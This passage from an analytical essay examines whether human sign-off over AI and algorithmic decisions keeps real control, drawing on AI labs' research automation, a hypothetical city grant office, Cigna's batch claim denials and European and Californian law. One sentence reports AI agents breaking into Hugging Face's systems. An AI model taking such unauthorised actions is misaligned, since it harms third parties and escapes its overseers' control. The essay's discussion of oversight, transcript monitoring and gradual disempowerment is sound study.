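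Those people may never face the question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "drifting" for entering a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. An organization can drift too, if it adds a summary tool one year and a recommendation the next. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues claim that humanity as a whole could lose its influence this way, without any single decision to give it up, as AI takes over more of the work that now makes institutions depend on people. People would decide on each step, perhaps without ever putting the combined effect on an agenda.

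### Who sets the direction of AI research?

AI companies are an unusual case because they use their own models to help build the next ones, so the vendor and the buyer are the same company. Its staff can retrain the model if they dislike its advice, but they might still take their premises from it without noticing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people "still set our research priorities". By the company's account, its staff also choose which findings and proposals deserve more work, and they make the decisions about expanding, halting or releasing a system. Most of these decisions concern what to aim for, so if the statement is right, people supply the main value premises.

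As part of its evidence, OpenAI sorts the text its AI agents produce by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning makes up a minimal share. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the code to test the project might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows that people were steering, but not whether they changed an agent's aim or fixed a mistake in its code.

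The company's pauses are better evidence. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, so people there can evidently call a halt. In August, OpenAI also restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by a further 59 percent the following week, but researchers seem to have moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Managers could stop a particular line of work much more easily than they could reduce the total, as a structural theorist would have expected.

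Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means a person gives Claude a broad instruction and keeps watch while Claude does most of the work. At the next level on Anthropic's scale, full autonomy, the AI also identifies the problem and decides what work it requires. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached that level in any area it measured.

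Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment the company ran earlier in the year, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far the agents closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so in Simon's terms they fixed what counted as success, but that goal left nearly everything else for the agents to work out.

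That division is less clear in everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which customers and other users worked with the company's coding tool. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, which included what to do and what counts as finished, and the model made the other 30 percent. People made about 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. These sessions are not the company's own research, and a model read the transcripts and judged who had decided what.

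Small choices of direction can also add up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for a model from April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgment than its staff. But it does give researchers a reason to start following the model's suggestions, and someone who follows enough of them may end up with a project they wouldn't have planned.

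### What evidence would show it?

The 26 percent figure can't establish who supplies the premises, partly because of how Anthropic produced it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude researched how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. Staff opinion isn't a safe substitute. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

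Mint reports that Anthropic's automated review flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human. Software chooses those 50, which are about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. No staff of realistic size could keep up without this sorting, but a reviewer could examine all 50 perfectly and still know nothing about a type of problem that the software ranks low. A random sample of the remaining flagged transcripts would help reviewers find such problems, for the same reason that it helped with the grant office's closed forms.

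*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, including controlled tests of oversight, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and the split of spending between equipment and labor. These would show how much of the work AI does. To find out who sets the direction of that work, a company would also need to record who first proposed each project, which alternatives were dropped before a manager saw the list, and who wrote the measure of success. If agents proposed most of the projects and people approved nearly all of them, people would have formal authority over the priorities but perhaps little real authority.

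Even then, the managers might simply agree with the proposals. A company could test this as in the bail trials, by hiding the agents' rankings from research managers in a random half of decisions about which projects to continue. Suppose managers continue 45 percent of the low-ranked projects when they can't see the ranking, and 30 percent when they can. Seeing the ranking then leads them to end 15 more of every 100 low-ranked projects. The test would miss any premise that managers had already absorbed from months of reading agents' summaries.

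Outsiders may be able to run such a test. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators would learn more if they could choose which decisions to examine, since a company that picks the cases also frames the review.

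## Does requiring a signature move the decision to an earlier stage?

The people who frame a decision can keep power over it even when someone else has to sign. A bolder claim is that requiring a signature itself moves decisions away from the signer, an effect that can be called displacement. The reasoning is that an organization that needs a person's approval will settle more beforehand than it would if its software could act alone.

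Suppose the city's software used to refuse all 3,000 low-scoring applications by itself, and the council then required an officer to sign each refusal. Officers now stop 150 of these refusals a year. The rule has given officers some decisions that the software used to make. It hasn't moved any decision to an earlier stage, even though the manager who set the threshold may still affect more people than the officers do. A decision would move earlier only if the manager reacted to the rule, perhaps by changing the threshold or closing more forms before an officer could see them.

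Simon, Bachrach and Baratz explain how a manager could move a decision to an earlier stage, but not why a signature rule would make anyone want to. The claim that signature rules have this effect therefore needs an account of incentives. Three seem plausible: careful review costs money, a signature can change which laws apply, and the public can blame the signer instead of the manager.

### Discretion that moved anyway

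Decisions can also move earlier for reasons unrelated to signatures. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers had changed the role of "street-level bureaucrats" in large Dutch agencies, such as those that handled student grants and traffic fines. The term is Michael Lipsky's, for officials who meet the public and have wide discretion in handling each case. In a "screen-level" agency, officials still handle cases, but templates and decision trees on their screens narrow what they can decide. In a "system-level" agency, software handles the ordinary cases, and discretion passes to the people who design it and turn legislation into code.

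Belgian migration law lets people apply for a residence permit from inside Belgium if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Lawmakers left the phrase open so that officials could respond to unforeseen events. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, imagines software that recommends decisions under this rule. Its developers would have to choose in advance which circumstances count as exceptional and which data can prove them. An official could still depart from a recommendation, but doing so might mean writing a justification, missing a target for closing files, or challenging a system they don't understand.

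Coding a rule can also introduce effects that nobody chose. In Idaho, a formula set care budgets for disabled adults, and recording that someone had "other neurological impairment(s)" lowered one kind of budget by $8,095. Smuha notes that any human assessor would have known such a person needs more help.

None of this is evidence for displacement, because in a system-level agency discretion has moved to the designers even though nobody signs the ordinary cases. If an agency buys software and adds a signature rule in the same year, discretion will probably move to the designers, and it would be easy to attribute that shift to the signature rule when the software caused it.

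### If a careful review takes 20 minutes

Suppose the council decides that four minutes a case is too little and requires officers to spend 20. Reviewing 3,000 cases would then take 1,000 hours. If the budget still pays for only 200 hours, officers can review 600 cases, and the manager has to do something about the other 2,400.

The manager could lower the threshold so that the city pays all 2,400 automatically, or close them before review, for instance by demanding a document that few of these applicants have. The table assumes that officers override 5 percent of the refusals they see, whatever the manager does.

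| Manager's response | Officer hours | Households paid | Refusals with a signature | Closed without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, four minutes a case | 200 | 7,150 | 2,850 | 0 |
| Pay the other 2,400 | 200 | 9,430 | 570 | 0 |
| Close the other 2,400 | 200 | 7,030 | 570 | 2,400 |
| Hire more officers | 1,000 | 7,150 | 2,850 | 0 |

If the manager pays or closes the 2,400 cases, the stricter rule has caused displacement, because one person now settles them all with a single change instead of leaving them to officers. Paying them helps 2,280 households, while closing them denies 120 households a grant they would otherwise have got. The burden of review can therefore cause displacement that either helps or harms households. The signed records would be identical either way, with 570 careful refusals.

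Which response is likelier depends on the size of the grant. Let v be the value of a grant, c the cost of reviewing one case and m the share of reviewed cases that an officer would pay. Compared with paying without looking, a review saves the city money when

(1 − m)v > c

At $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. If a grant is worth $4,000 and officers pay 5 percent of the cases they review, the average review saves $3,800 compared with paying every case. Paying all 2,400 cases to avoid 800 hours of work would cost the city about $9.1 million in extra grants, while hiring officers for those hours would cost $48,000, so a sensible council would hire them. A manager who can't move money between the grant and staff budgets may still close the cases, because that fits both budgets.

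The same review of a $15 claim would cost more than it saved, so the city would do better to pay the claim without reviewing it. Something similar happened at a large American health insurer.

### Cigna's list

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) reports that at the insurer Cigna, staff normally entered a claim into the system, a nurse screened it and a company doctor reviewed it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by paying claims for cheap tests.

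Cigna hired Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, in 2010 to find savings. He and his team worked on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a list of the tests and procedures the company would accept for each illness. Software compared each claim with the list and sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

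At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the grant officers' four minutes a case, they would take 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors for the two months.

A 2014 corporate presentation shows what the lower cost made possible. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating, without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, and Cigna added it. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, so denying these claims after a full review would have lost money if each review cost even $200.

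This history supports the cost mechanism, though critics of sign-off might not expect the direction of the effect. While review was expensive, Cigna moved the decision to an earlier stage by adopting a general policy of paying claims without a doctor looking at each one, which favored patients. When signing became cheap, the company could refuse claims. Requiring doctors to look properly at each file might therefore have protected patients whose files no doctor ever opened.

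The evidence is limited to corporate documents and accounts from former staff, and it doesn't isolate the effect of making denials easier to sign. The list also let software find mismatches that a nurse would otherwise have had to look for, so some of the new denials may have come from easier searching. Muney argued that the system also protected patients from unneeded or harmful care, and that hiring many more doctors to review each denial would make medicine more expensive.

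One patient's appeal suggests that slower review would not have fixed everything. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that showed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, lacked vitamin D. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor apparently took the time to look at his records but still worked from a premise that ruled him out.

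Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood even if every appeal had succeeded. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to the company that if its reversal rates elsewhere were similar to those for PxDx, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. ProPublica reported that the rate elsewhere, about 80 percent, was for requests for approval before treatment. That makes it a poor guide to PxDx, especially since the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

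Pressure to work quickly can matter even when doctors do open files. Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, said that managers cared more about how quickly she worked than about whether she was right. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how a nurse listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day caught the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. By her account, her bosses put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. Her account concerns ordinary review rather than batch signing and is one side of a dispute with her employer, but it suggests how an employer could reduce the time doctors spend on review without changing the software.

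### The company's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that its reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. In a court answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to help determine whether some services were medically necessary.

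Cigna gave a fuller reply in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of a class-action lawsuit summarized their positions. It disputed the 1.2-second figure and said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. On this account, the doctors could work quickly because the policies already reflected medical research. That is a fair defense of deciding premises in advance, and one Simon would have recognized, but it works only if the coverage policy and the codes contain everything relevant to a patient's case.

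Patients filed the lawsuit in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had presented unrebutted evidence that PxDx didn't process their bills. The judge allowed the other three to claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and two of them to sue under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that these claims went forward in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

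California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors reviewed the claims. The judge rejected that argument because, if the patients' allegations were true, the algorithm was denying the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each couldn't even oversee it. A judge has to assume at this stage of a lawsuit that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle what Cigna's doctors did.

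The judge also found that federal law on employee benefits didn't override California's rule, partly because requiring a professional's review makes insurers more likely to pay claims. He relied on the patients' allegation that PxDx let Cigna refuse claims it used to pay. He added that Californians can no longer accept review by a machine in exchange for a lower premium. If careful review makes insurers pay more claims, customers may cover some of the cost.

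By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Under the schedule both sides had proposed, Cigna's opposition is due in January 2027. If the case reaches trial, lawyers will be able to question doctors and managers about what happened before a batch of denials reached a doctor's screen.

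### When a signature changes which law applies

European law gives organizations a different reason to add a reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. All of these require safeguards, which for contracts and consent must include the right to have a human intervene.

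Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature takes a decision outside the article, an organization that wants to avoid Article 22 will look for the least demanding form of sign-off that counts. It can then leave the substance of the decision to the software, which it might not have been allowed to do openly. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidance, which rejects token gestures and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

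The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA told her what it was but wouldn't say how it had weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

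The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If the law applied only to the lender's refusal, the woman would be left unprotected, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

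The ruling recognizes that the real decision can come before the formal one. It also weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, since a lender's signature no longer keeps the agency's score outside Article 22 when the lender nearly always follows it. But the Court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. Agreement in almost every case may mean that lenders defer to the score, or that they would have refused the same people anyway. The applicant would want an explanation in either case, so the test may be sensible for a court even though it measures deference poorly.

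A later ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, made the right to an explanation more specific. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the account would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

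Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. For systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, these duties apply only from December 2027. The Act largely excludes software that does only preparatory work, unless it profiles people. That exception may tempt an organization to describe its software's recommendations as preparation for a human decision.

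California's definition of human involvement is easier to test. The state's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions must comply with the rules on those tools from January 2027. The rules cover tools that replace human decision-making, or nearly do so. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the tool's output, analyze that output along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

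The regulations don't cover cities, but they are a useful test for the grant office. Its officers have the authority to change a decision and can read the file. But an officer who sees only the word "refuse" may not know how to interpret it, and four minutes may be too short to analyze much else. If the same rules applied, the city would have to train its officers and give them more time, or accept the duties that come with an automated decision. A stricter definition makes it harder to avoid those duties with a nominal reviewer, but it also makes review more expensive, which increases the incentive to keep cases away from reviewers.

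### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued in 2019 that human operators can similarly protect the reputation of a technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems.

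A signature could move decisions earlier in this way if it lets framers worry less about the harm their choices do. The grant office's threshold shows how. Without review, the best threshold is W / (W + R), or 60 percent if a wrong payment (W) does 1.5 times the harm of a wrong refusal (R). Now suppose that officers must sign refusals and that the public blames them for half the harm of each wrong one. A manager who cares only about their own share of the blame will count R at half its value:

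1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75 percent

The manager still answers for automatic payments, which nobody signs, so W stays the same. The threshold rises by 15 points and more cases go to officers with a recommendation to refuse. No one has learned anything new about the applicants. (A manager who expected officers to catch some of the mistakes might also raise the threshold, for a better reason.)

But blame can also have the opposite effect. An officer who expects to answer for wrong refusals may check more carefully and override more often. In Kentucky, meanwhile, the recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame. Who made the recommendation probably matters, because people can plausibly blame an elected legislature but not an unnamed analyst.

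At Cigna, the doctors who signed the denials received only some of the blame. A doctor's name appeared on van Terheyden's denial letter, and journalists published how many claims she and two colleagues had rejected. But the journalists also identified Muney as the system's developer, and the patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection that oversight policies promise against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Policymakers who believe in that protection may adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have rejected. If something goes wrong, the vendors and officials behind the system can blame the human reviewer.

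On this view, a signature rule most affects the decision whether to use the software at all. A council that would never let a model refuse grants on its own might accept the same model if officers sign off on its decisions, and then pay little attention to how often the officers catch its mistakes. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using it and show evidence that people can oversee it, and that the public should be able to review their case.

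His claim about human ability is too broad if it means that oversight never works, because call workers in Allegheny County often discounted faulty scores. But his proposal would still suit the county, which could have shown that its workers had information the model lacked. That would be harder to show for a doctor who signs 50 denials at a time.

### How to test for displacement

The bail trials can't show whether signature rules cause displacement, because they changed what judges saw, and a judge had to decide every case in both groups. A test of displacement would vary whether a person must approve the result, or how carefully they must do so, and then look at what framers do.

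Suppose a city starts requiring 20-minute reviews in January and a similar city doesn't. In the first city, closures before scoring rise from 1,200 to 2,000 a year. In the second, they rise from 1,000 to 1,300, perhaps because both cities get more applications. If the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the rule caused

(2,000 − 1,200) − (1,300 − 1,000) = 500 extra closures

A researcher would need to make the same comparison for automatic payments, since a city that lowers its threshold also moves decisions to an earlier stage. Counting only closures would make this displacement look harmful even where most of it helped applicants. The researcher would also need to track the threshold, the options on the reviewer's screen and the share of cases that reach a person.

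The case of Cigna's nerve test is a rough version of this comparison in reverse, since the cost of a signed denial fell and the company planned thousands more of them. But there is no similar insurer that kept the old process to compare it with, and the case shows what the company intended rather than what happened to all its claims. The rules due to apply in California in January 2027 and in Europe that December offer a better chance to make the comparison, because organizations and researchers know the dates in advance. A regulator could ask for each organization's thresholds, closure rates and automatic approvals now and again a year after the rules apply.
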